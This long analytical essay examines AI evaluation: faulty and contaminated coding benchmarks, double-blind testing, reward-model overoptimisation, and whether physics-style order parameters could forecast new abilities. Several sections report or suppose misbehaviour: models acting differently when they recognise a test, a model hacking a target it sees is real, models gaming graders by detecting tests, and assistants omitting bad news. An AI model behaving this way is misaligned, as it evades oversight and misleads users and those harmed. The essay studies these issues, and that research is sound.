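Other kinds of failure, such as saturation, are much easier to notice. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. They responded by writing a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, with questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

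A benchmark can quickly become too easy for leading models. SWE-bench Pro asks models to change real software projects. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, reports that the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That pace is a problem for a team that takes a year to write a benchmark, but the rising scores make the problem visible.

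When scores level off, people can still misjudge the cause, as they did with the benchmark that SWE-bench Pro was meant to replace.

### Failures that testers find only by looking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers removed problems they considered unfair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either models had reached the limit of their ability or something was wrong with the remaining problems.

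OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first is faulty problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

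That percentage applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could fairly pass any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already at 81%. OpenAI's case is strong on this point, because there was very little room left to measure improvement.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model the official solutions and let it spend up to 15 turns trying to get three other models to recite them. For some problems, all three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is convincing evidence that all three had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI also says that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect such exposure,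 which may well be true, but the experiment didn't measure how much memorised solutions raised scores.

Unfair problems lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, so the two faults together can produce a believable score. Two models with the same score might have reached it in different ways.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. Software engineers judged 34.1% of the public tasks broken, while a process that relied more on AI agents found 27.4% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is probably in part because some of those tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. By then, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from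 its index of coding agents, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported.

People relied on the scores while these failures went unnoticed. But finding them took money and patience, and did not require a new theory of how models change. OpenAI adds that such audits are getting easier because AI agents can now run the tests and examine the failures.

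### Google's work on secret questions and reliability

Testing itself can also cause contamination. An outside tester normally has to send questions to the company that runs the model, and must trust the company not to keep them. The company could instead hand over the model, but it won't want to do that.

In August 2026, three months after Wang's essay, Google DeepMind announced a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read. The testers never see the model's parameters, and Google never sees the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google can't see the answers either. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that lets each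 side submit its material and approve the run.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, fast models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unpublished questions, and AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, used questions from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had private material to protect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried the software in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2.

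Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions, by accident or otherwise, but it doesn't improve the questions. The fund adviser would still pass a secret test that counts only false statements.

Google's other project concerns inconsistency, which average scores can hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and related questions.

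Occasional random errors would produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to someone who wants to leave a model running unattended. But it doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once.

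They chose what to test partly from failures that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out. Users had already found these weaknesses, and the exam measures them more carefully. Neither this approach nor the double-blind pilot is a method for finding a kind of behaviour that nobody has yet noticed.

### Models that recognise a test

A score can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was the first model they saw suggest without prompting that it was being tested. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test of whether it would depart from its main goal. This figure includes only the cases in which the model wrote the thought down. Shi and colleagues cite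 2025 experiments in which leading models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, and in which reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 1%. The model will appear five times safer, although its behaviour in ordinary situations has not changed.

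Of the documented problems, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested comes closest to Wang's claim. The questions are the same and have not leaked, yet this new ability has changed what the score means. Testers can look for it, for example by reading the model's written reasoning or comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. But the reasoning may not mention the test, and real use seldom includes a situation that closely matches a test of something dangerous.

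### Models that mistake reality for a test

A model could also make the opposite mistake and think a real situation is a test. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skill and tells it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the test environment to the internet. The model sees signs that its target is real and breaks in anyway.

A test of hacking skill normally rewards a model for breaking in without measuring whether it will stop when it finds signs that the target belongs to somebody. If the environment had been sealed as intended, the same conduct would probably have looked like ordinary success. The developer would learn about this behaviour only because the set-up failed, not from a test designed to find it.

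Asking the model about right and wrong might not reveal the problem either. It could answer that breaking into a stranger's system is harmful and still do it during a task. Similarly, the models that Ren and colleagues tested gave one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure.

That possibility is a serious problem for any question-and-answer safety test, because a model's answers could be accurate, consistent and well argued and still give a false idea of how it would act. To find out how it would act, testers would have to put it in a situation and watch.

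### Does a sound test break?

At least one reader of Wang's essay thought he had it backwards. The reader argued that a good eval still works after a model gains an ability; a test of arithmetic, for example, still measures arithmetic. The reader also argued that people can write an eval only after someone has demonstrated the behaviour it tests, because there are endless possible tests for things no model can do.

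The first point is right about many individual tests, including the mathematics benchmarks that stayed valid when reasoning models arrived. But the conclusion that people draw from the whole collection can still be wrong. A developer who releases a model because it passed 50 safety tests is assuming that those tests cover the harmful things it is likely to do. A new behaviour can make that assumption false while all 50 tests remain sound. Wang's phrase "our entire evaluation infrastructure" makes more sense as a claim about this use of tests than about each test by itself. The objection can also fail for an individual test, because a test that used to work can stop working as a model gets better at recognising it.

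The second point is too strong. Hasani Balyani and colleagues built a test for strategic withholding of information without first having an example of a model doing it. They took the strategy from economic theory and worked out exactly what it would look like. The models mostly didn't use it, which was worth knowing. Shi and colleagues, drawing partly on philosophical work about human deception, list seven things a model could mislead people about and three ways of doing so. Existing benchmarks neglect many of the 21 combinations, and a tester could start on those without waiting for an incident.

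A weaker version of the objection still holds. A tester may not need to have seen a behaviour to test for it, but does need a description of it, and so far those descriptions have come from theory, human conduct or models that have already misbehaved. It is unclear whether automated audits, in which other models search for failures, could work without such a description. The cases documented so far don't show how much we need that kind of search, because people also leave out bad news, memorise answers and behave well for an examiner, so in principle someone could have written a test for any of these behaviours beforehand.

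## Is evaluation what limits the next advance in AI?

The boldest claim in Wang's essay is that evaluation, rather than training, architecture or data, is the bottleneck in AI development. His reason is that "if you can evaluate correctly, you can train correctly". According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on post-training, developers use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the checkpoint they release. A bad test can therefore lead to a bad model. But calling evaluation the bottleneck is a stronger claim, because it implies that better tests alone would greatly speed up a developer's progress and that more computing power alone would not.

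### How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning uses scores directly to change the model. In one common version, the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. This difference is called the advantage. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the size of each answer's advantage.

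The model's only information about which answers are good comes from the grader. If the grader passes a wrong answer, training reinforces it just as strongly as a right one. A model rewarded for passing a set of software tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to detect the tests and return the expected output. If both methods get full marks, they receive the same reward.

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.6%, and even a perfect grader will almost always return 64 zeros.

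### What happens when the score is slightly wrong

According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The best-known measurement of this effect in language models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The paper studies reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

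Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to judge answers, because asking people to judge enough of them would have been too expensive. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for a high score from one of the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

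The simplest way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from the model's normal output. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of four answers gives a d of about 0.8, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000, the most they tried, gives 3.2.

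They found that the true reward followed the formula

true reward = d(a − bd)

where a sets how fast the reward rises at first and b how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2. It peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than the ones the model started with. The proxy score keeps rising the whole way. These values of a and b are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. In the actual experiments, the rise and fall happened at much shorter distances. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

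Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a different formula, d(a − b ln d). Bigger proxies and more training data raised the true reward the language model could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Simple random mistakes in a grader can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, half a point of real quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or the proxies had systematic faults that optimisation could exploit.

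This supports Wang's view that a wrong test misleads everything that comes after it. Another of their results helps his case less. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The stronger model did not exploit the grader more than the weaker one did. But this was a brief comparison of two small models, and neither could act over many steps or edit its own tests.

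Some later training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences, but over-optimisation still occurs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured true quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. They also tried correcting for the length of answers, since an answer can be preferred just for being longer. The correction didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

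### How much evaluation data is enough?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the size of the preference dataset affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let K be the KL divergence that the developer allows between the original model and the trained one, and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The best possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

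√min(K, ln M)

so the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With 1,000 comparisons, ln M is about 6.9. Leaving constants aside, a developer who lets K go much beyond 7 gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. With a million comparisons, ln M is 13.8, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is independent of the others. They then tested it by training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But it describes learning from comparisons, so it has little bearing on fields like arithmetic, where a program can grade any number of answers with almost no effort.

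The formula gives Wang's claim a precise meaning, at least in this setting. Evaluation is the bottleneck when ln M is smaller than K, and more training against the same reward model is then wasted or harmful. When K is smaller, extra preference data doesn't help until the developer trains harder. The bottleneck can therefore shift between evaluation and training during a single project.

### The case for Wang's claim

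Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument a year before Wang. In *The Second Half* (2025), he says that reinforcement learning has finally begun to generalise, and that one recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. He predicts that the field will therefore move from solving problems to defining them, and that "evaluation becomes more important than training".

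Yao is mostly concerned with usefulness. Models have beaten people at chess and on bar exams without changing the economy as much as one might expect, and he suspects the tests are part of the reason. A typical benchmark gives a model 500 separate tasks and averages the scores. An engineer does tasks one after another in the same code and gets better at them as she learns the code. A test of separate tasks gives developers no reason to build a model that can improve in this way.

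His argument also depends on timing, since he holds that evaluation matters more now that a good training recipe exists. This implies that training was the harder problem before. By the same reasoning, the emphasis would presumably shift back to training if the recipe stopped working.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) comes closest to Wang's premise. The law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Wei lists five things that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the verdict has little noise, and the check can rank answers by quality instead of just passing or failing them. A Sudoku puzzle does well on nearly all of these, while financial advice does badly on most of them, particularly if the adviser left something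 out.

Mathematical proof is the best case for the law. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a persuasive but wrong argument fails. In 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous open problems, and computers have checked versions of many of the proofs. For example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the proof was in Lean a day after the models found it.

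A smaller contrast comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The same issue describes a test of six models on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs. The verifier's law predicts this contrast, because it is easier to tell whether a model has won a game than whether it has written a good research article. But the office tasks may also just be harder, and two examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

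### Good graders that had to wait for better models

The history of proof checkers is also the best argument against Wang. The first ones date from the late 1960s and Lean from 2013, so for decades mathematicians had a nearly perfect grader that no AI system could use to settle a major open problem. The models improved far more than the checkers did. Good evaluation was clearly not enough to produce the results of 2026, though it may have been necessary.

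Much of the delay comes from the training signal. A proof checker normally gives no credit for a nearly correct proof, so a model that never produces a valid proof of a hard theorem learns nothing from its attempts. To start learning, it needs some chance of success, which has to come from pretraining, easier theorems or many more attempts.

Wang could reply that this is still a problem of evaluation, since a finer test could give credit for a promising first step. Partial credit helps, and Wei includes it in his list. But someone who knew how to score the first steps toward solving an unsolved problem would already know a lot about how to solve it. If "evaluate correctly" includes that knowledge, the premise is nearly true by definition and gives a developer little guidance on what to build.

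With local smoothing, the models found the proof before the Lean version was written, so the checker confirmed the result but did not guide the search for it, although checked proofs may well have helped to train the models. The search can also be very large. According to Live science in September 2026, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, which would have been a century of work for one agent.

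Even correct scores may not determine what a model learns. In Zhao and colleagues' question-forming experiment, every training example was correct, yet some models learned a rule about word order instead of the grammatical one. Adding sentences on which the two rules differ is the obvious fix, but someone has to think of the word-order rule before they can choose those sentences.

A language model learns most of what it knows from pretraining, where it is scored on how well it predicts the next token, and not from evaluation in Wang's sense. Hardly anyone wants a next-token predictor for its own sake, but for years developers improved many of the abilities they did want in models by lowering prediction error, which measured none of those abilities directly.

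### What developers credit for their progress

Google's flagship model of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend of the company's earlier models. Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. But The News International reported that by late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, though neither his explanation nor the earlier one mentions better tests.

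Other reports fit the emphasis on compute. An engineer who spoke anonymously to Fortune in August 2026 said that when something is doing badly, Google usually responds with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of compute. After Argon came out, Pichai said in an interview that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that the company's AI researchers could have the chips. Long Yue's (龙玥) *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("The Google CEO's latest interview") also quotes him as saying that some scarcity is good for researchers because it drives them to find more efficient methods.

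A company's account of its own success is weak evidence of what caused it. "Organisational investment" could include a lot of work on evaluation, and Google had reasons to talk about its spending on chips. But Google gave up revenue for those chips, which suggests that its managers expected more computing power to produce better models with roughly the tests they already had.

The evidence about Anthropic is more detailed. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

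*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a good reason to buy more research compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than to train the company's models. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, doubling research compute alone by 1.37, and doubling both by 2. Once he allows for the extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

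An equation like this one has no strict bottleneck, because more of either input always helps, although it helps less if the other stays fixed. In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, increasing the larger quantity does nothing. Wang writes as if AI development as a whole worked like the second case, but he offers no evidence for that.

Greenblatt's equation has no separate term for evaluation. Tests take researchers' time and computing power, so both of those terms presumably include some of evaluation's effect, and the dispute over Anthropic can't show how much it matters. METR looked for anything that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottleneck. This is evidence against Wang's case, but only for the kind of work METR could measure. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are easy to grade, and bad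 evaluation would do most of its damage on tasks that are harder to grade.

### Limits on capability and limits on safety

Wang's claim could mean that poor evaluation stops developers from making more capable models, or that it stops them from doing so safely. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the first one. Several widely used benchmarks turned out to be faulty. Of the eight benchmarks that Epoch AI had just reviewed in October, Mantell and Stewart list one as verified, three as flawed and four as giving too little information for a verdict. Models kept improving anyway, at Anthropic perhaps twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing quickly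 while becoming harder to measure. If measurement limited those abilities, one would expect their growth to slow as measurement got worse.

The same facts support the second claim. Developers' safety policies often set thresholds of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. That works only if someone can tell when a model has reached a threshold. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had unusually good access for an outside group, including a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But even looking back over several months, it could conclude only that it was plausible those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

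Even the size of the speed-up was uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1 the pace has hardly changed, but at 2.9 a safety team that used to have a year to prepare for the next level of ability has about four months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't do much to narrow the range.

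Developers can train larger models even if they can't evaluate them well. Poor evaluation limits safe scaling only if a developer is willing to wait when test results are unclear, and a developer with strong competitors has good reasons not to wait.

Mistakes in evaluating capability also tend to come to light, while mistakes in evaluating safety may not. If a company's benchmarks overstate how well its model writes software, customers' programs fail, customers complain and some leave. Real use provides a second test that the company did not have to design. But a customer whose assistant leaves out bad news about an investment may be happy with it and not complain.

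## Is there a quantity that would warn of a change in advance?

Wang wants researchers to look for order parameters that would warn of a change in kind, and he cites two studies of neural networks as signs that such measurements can exist. The iron magnet illustrates the uses and limits of an order parameter.

### What happens when a magnet heats up

The magnetisation is the order parameter, and temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter changes to take the iron from one phase to the other. In the simplest model of a magnet, each atom responds to the average direction of all the others. If m is the magnetisation as a fraction of its maximum, T the absolute temperature and T_c the critical temperature, then

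m = tanh(m × T_c / T)

For iron, T_c is about 1,043 kelvin, or 770 °C. At half that temperature in kelvin, the model gives a magnetisation of 96%. This falls to 53% about 100 degrees below T_c and 17% about 10 degrees below. It is zero at T_c and above.

This is a continuous, or second-order, transition, because the magnetisation falls to zero without a jump. Boiling is an abrupt, or first-order, transition. When water turns to steam at 100 °C, its density drops by a factor of about 1,600 with no stage in between.

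A continuous transition usually comes with a warning, because small disturbances have larger and larger effects as it approaches. Physicists call the size of this response the susceptibility. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, show that a strong rise in susceptibility gives early warning that a network of linked nodes is about to break into small pieces. An abrupt transition may come without any such sign. For example, water at 99 °C, just below boiling, is only slightly less dense than water at 90 °C.

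The order parameter may not give advance warning either. Iron cooling from 900 °C has no magnetisation until it reaches 770 °C, so someone measuring only magnetisation would not detect the new phase until it arrived. To predict it, they would need a thermometer and the critical temperature, or a measurement of susceptibility. An order parameter would therefore give Wang only part of what he wants, because it identifies a change but a developer also needs a quantity that starts to change beforehand.

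A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. It is a collective effect, and a single spin, the magnetic moment of one atom, cannot have one, as *Landauer Bound and Continuous Phase Transitions* points out. With any finite number of atoms, the average properties change smoothly with temperature, however quickly. Small systems are also noisy. Well above the critical temperature, the magnetisation of N atoms typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 atoms but one part in 100 billion for a lump of iron with 10²² atoms. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev note that finite size makes the critical point hard to predict. A language model has billions of parameters, but perhaps only a small part of the network produces a given ability, so we can't tell from physics alone how sharp the change will be.

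### A network that learned to add

One of Wang's two studies concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after memorising its training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind most language models, to do addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

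Nanda and colleagues analyzed the trained network and found that it turns numbers into rotations. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes an angle of 360° × k × a / 113. When k is 1, 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°. Their sum is 477.9°, or 117.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 37. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using standard trigonometric identities. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct.

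A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours, 36 and 38, score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else improved it by 70%.

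They then went back through training with two new measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies and a constant, then measured the loss to see how well the rotation method works by itself. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should draw on all frequencies, so deleting five should do little harm to a network that relies on memory and a lot to one that uses rotations. Using the two measures, they divided training into three stages.

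| Stage | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A tester who looked only at the scores would have reported no progress for 8,000 epochs, although the network was building the method that later solved the problem. The scores jumped in the cleanup stage, when training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, caused this because the rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does.

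This shows that an internal measure can move long before a score does. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted and excluded losses only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network used. They also tracked how strongly the network concentrated on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing those frequencies in advance. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, at about the same time as the jump. They write that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

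*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* attempts such a prediction. The 2026 paper uses spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's internal variation is spread over different directions, and fits a formula for the time left before grokking:

time left = C × (H − H*)^1.65

Here H is the current entropy, H* is a threshold and C is a constant. When the gap between H and H* halves, the predicted wait falls by about two-thirds. Across ten training runs, the entropy gap explained 54% of the variation in waiting time. The reported average warning is about 12,000 steps, counted from when the prediction first comes within 20% of the truth. This count is generous because nobody can tell that a prediction is within 20% until the event has happened.

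### Predicting what a network will forget

Wang's other study deals with forgetting. A network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) worked out when this happens in wide networks, which have many artificial neurons in each layer. Their network learns the second task without access to the first task's examples, and a penalty discourages large changes to its parameters.

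When both tasks use the same output layer, two order parameters predict how much the network forgets. One, γ_RF, measures how far the features that matter for one task also matter for the other. The other, γ_rule, measures how similarly the tasks use those shared features. In a simplified version of the theory,

forgetting = 2 × (γ_RF − γ_rule)

Forgetting is the squared error on the first task's training examples, scaled so that always answering zero gives 1. If γ_RF is 0.6 and γ_rule is 0.5, forgetting is 0.2. If the second task uses many of the same features in a conflicting way, so that γ_rule is only 0.1, forgetting rises to 1. Unrelated tasks have low values of both and interfere little. Overlap between the tasks' inputs alone did not predict forgetting.

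The phase transition appears when each task has its own output layer. It depends on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of neurons in a layer, and on γ_sim, an overall measure of the tasks' similarity that runs from −1 to 1. Below a load of 1, the network keeps the first task and can usually learn the second. Above 1, there is a critical load:

critical load = 1 / γ_sim²

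When the load is between 1 and its critical value, the network remembers the first task perfectly and fits every training example of the second, but fails completely on new examples of the second. Above the critical load, it abruptly starts to succeed on new examples and forgets part of the first task. If γ_sim is zero or negative, this change never happens, however many examples there are.

Shan and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of image tasks whose overlap they could control, and then on standard benchmarks. In one benchmark, the second task is to recognise handwritten digits with some of the pixels shuffled. At a shuffling ratio of 5%, γ_sim was 0.81 and the predicted critical load was 1.51. At 15%, they were 0.56 and 3.19. A network with a load of 2 should therefore cope with the 5% shuffle and fail on the 15% one. The calculated performance changed abruptly where the formula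 predicted. Networks trained in the ordinary way behaved similarly, though Shan and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement for them.

γ_sim is closer to a warning than the grokking measures are, because anyone with the training data for both tasks can calculate it before the network learns the second. In the comparison with the magnet, γ_sim and the load are more like temperature, and the amount of forgetting distinguishes the phases.

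But the theory concerns forgetting across a sequence of tasks, not the appearance of new abilities in a language model. Its main results on the phase transition cover two tasks and a network with one hidden layer, in the limit where the network and the dataset both become infinitely large. The theory also needs examples of both tasks, so a developer can't calculate how similar a model's present skills are to an ability nobody has named.

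### Transitions in small language models

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length and variety of its words, how many were real words, and how far the word counts departed from a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. These measures changed together early in training, when random fragments gave way to coherent words, but the ordinary loss curve showed no obvious break.

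Hong and Hong suggest that coherence at the level of words acts as an order parameter. It reveals a change that doesn't show up in the loss. But it is measured on text the model is already producing, so it can show when the change happened but can't predict it. Choosing this measure also required knowing beforehand that words were worth counting.

Other work has concentrated on induction heads, which are easier to define. An attention head is a part of a transformer that sets how much each position in a text draws on other positions. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Lun Wang" and the token "Lun" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Wang". It depends on a copy head in an earlier layer, which records which token came before each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal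 workings of models, reports that induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. The models became much better at using long texts during the same period, but the average loss showed only a small bump.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how a copy head arises. Their network has one attention layer, and its only task is to output the previous token at every position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable for a given number of training examples. They reduced the answer to two order parameters, one for attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and one for attention fixed on the previous token.

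The theory predicts an abrupt transition in softmax attention, the standard kind, in which the attention weights are positive and add up to 1. Two patterns compete, and at about 300 training examples the one closer to copying overtakes the other, so the loss drops suddenly. In linear attention, a simpler variant, the network first passes through a continuous transition to even attention and then moves gradually towards copying. Lavie and colleagues confirmed both results by sampling from the calculated probabilities and by training networks with Adam, a standard training algorithm.

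A single design choice can thus determine whether the same skill arrives suddenly or gradually. The theory also predicts where the transition should fall in this small problem. But its control parameter is the amount of data, and it describes the most probable pattern, which a given training run may not reach. When two patterns are almost equally good, different runs may settle into different ones. That might help explain why Zhao and colleagues' identically trained models fell into two groups, though neither team has tested the connection.

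### Forecasts made before the event

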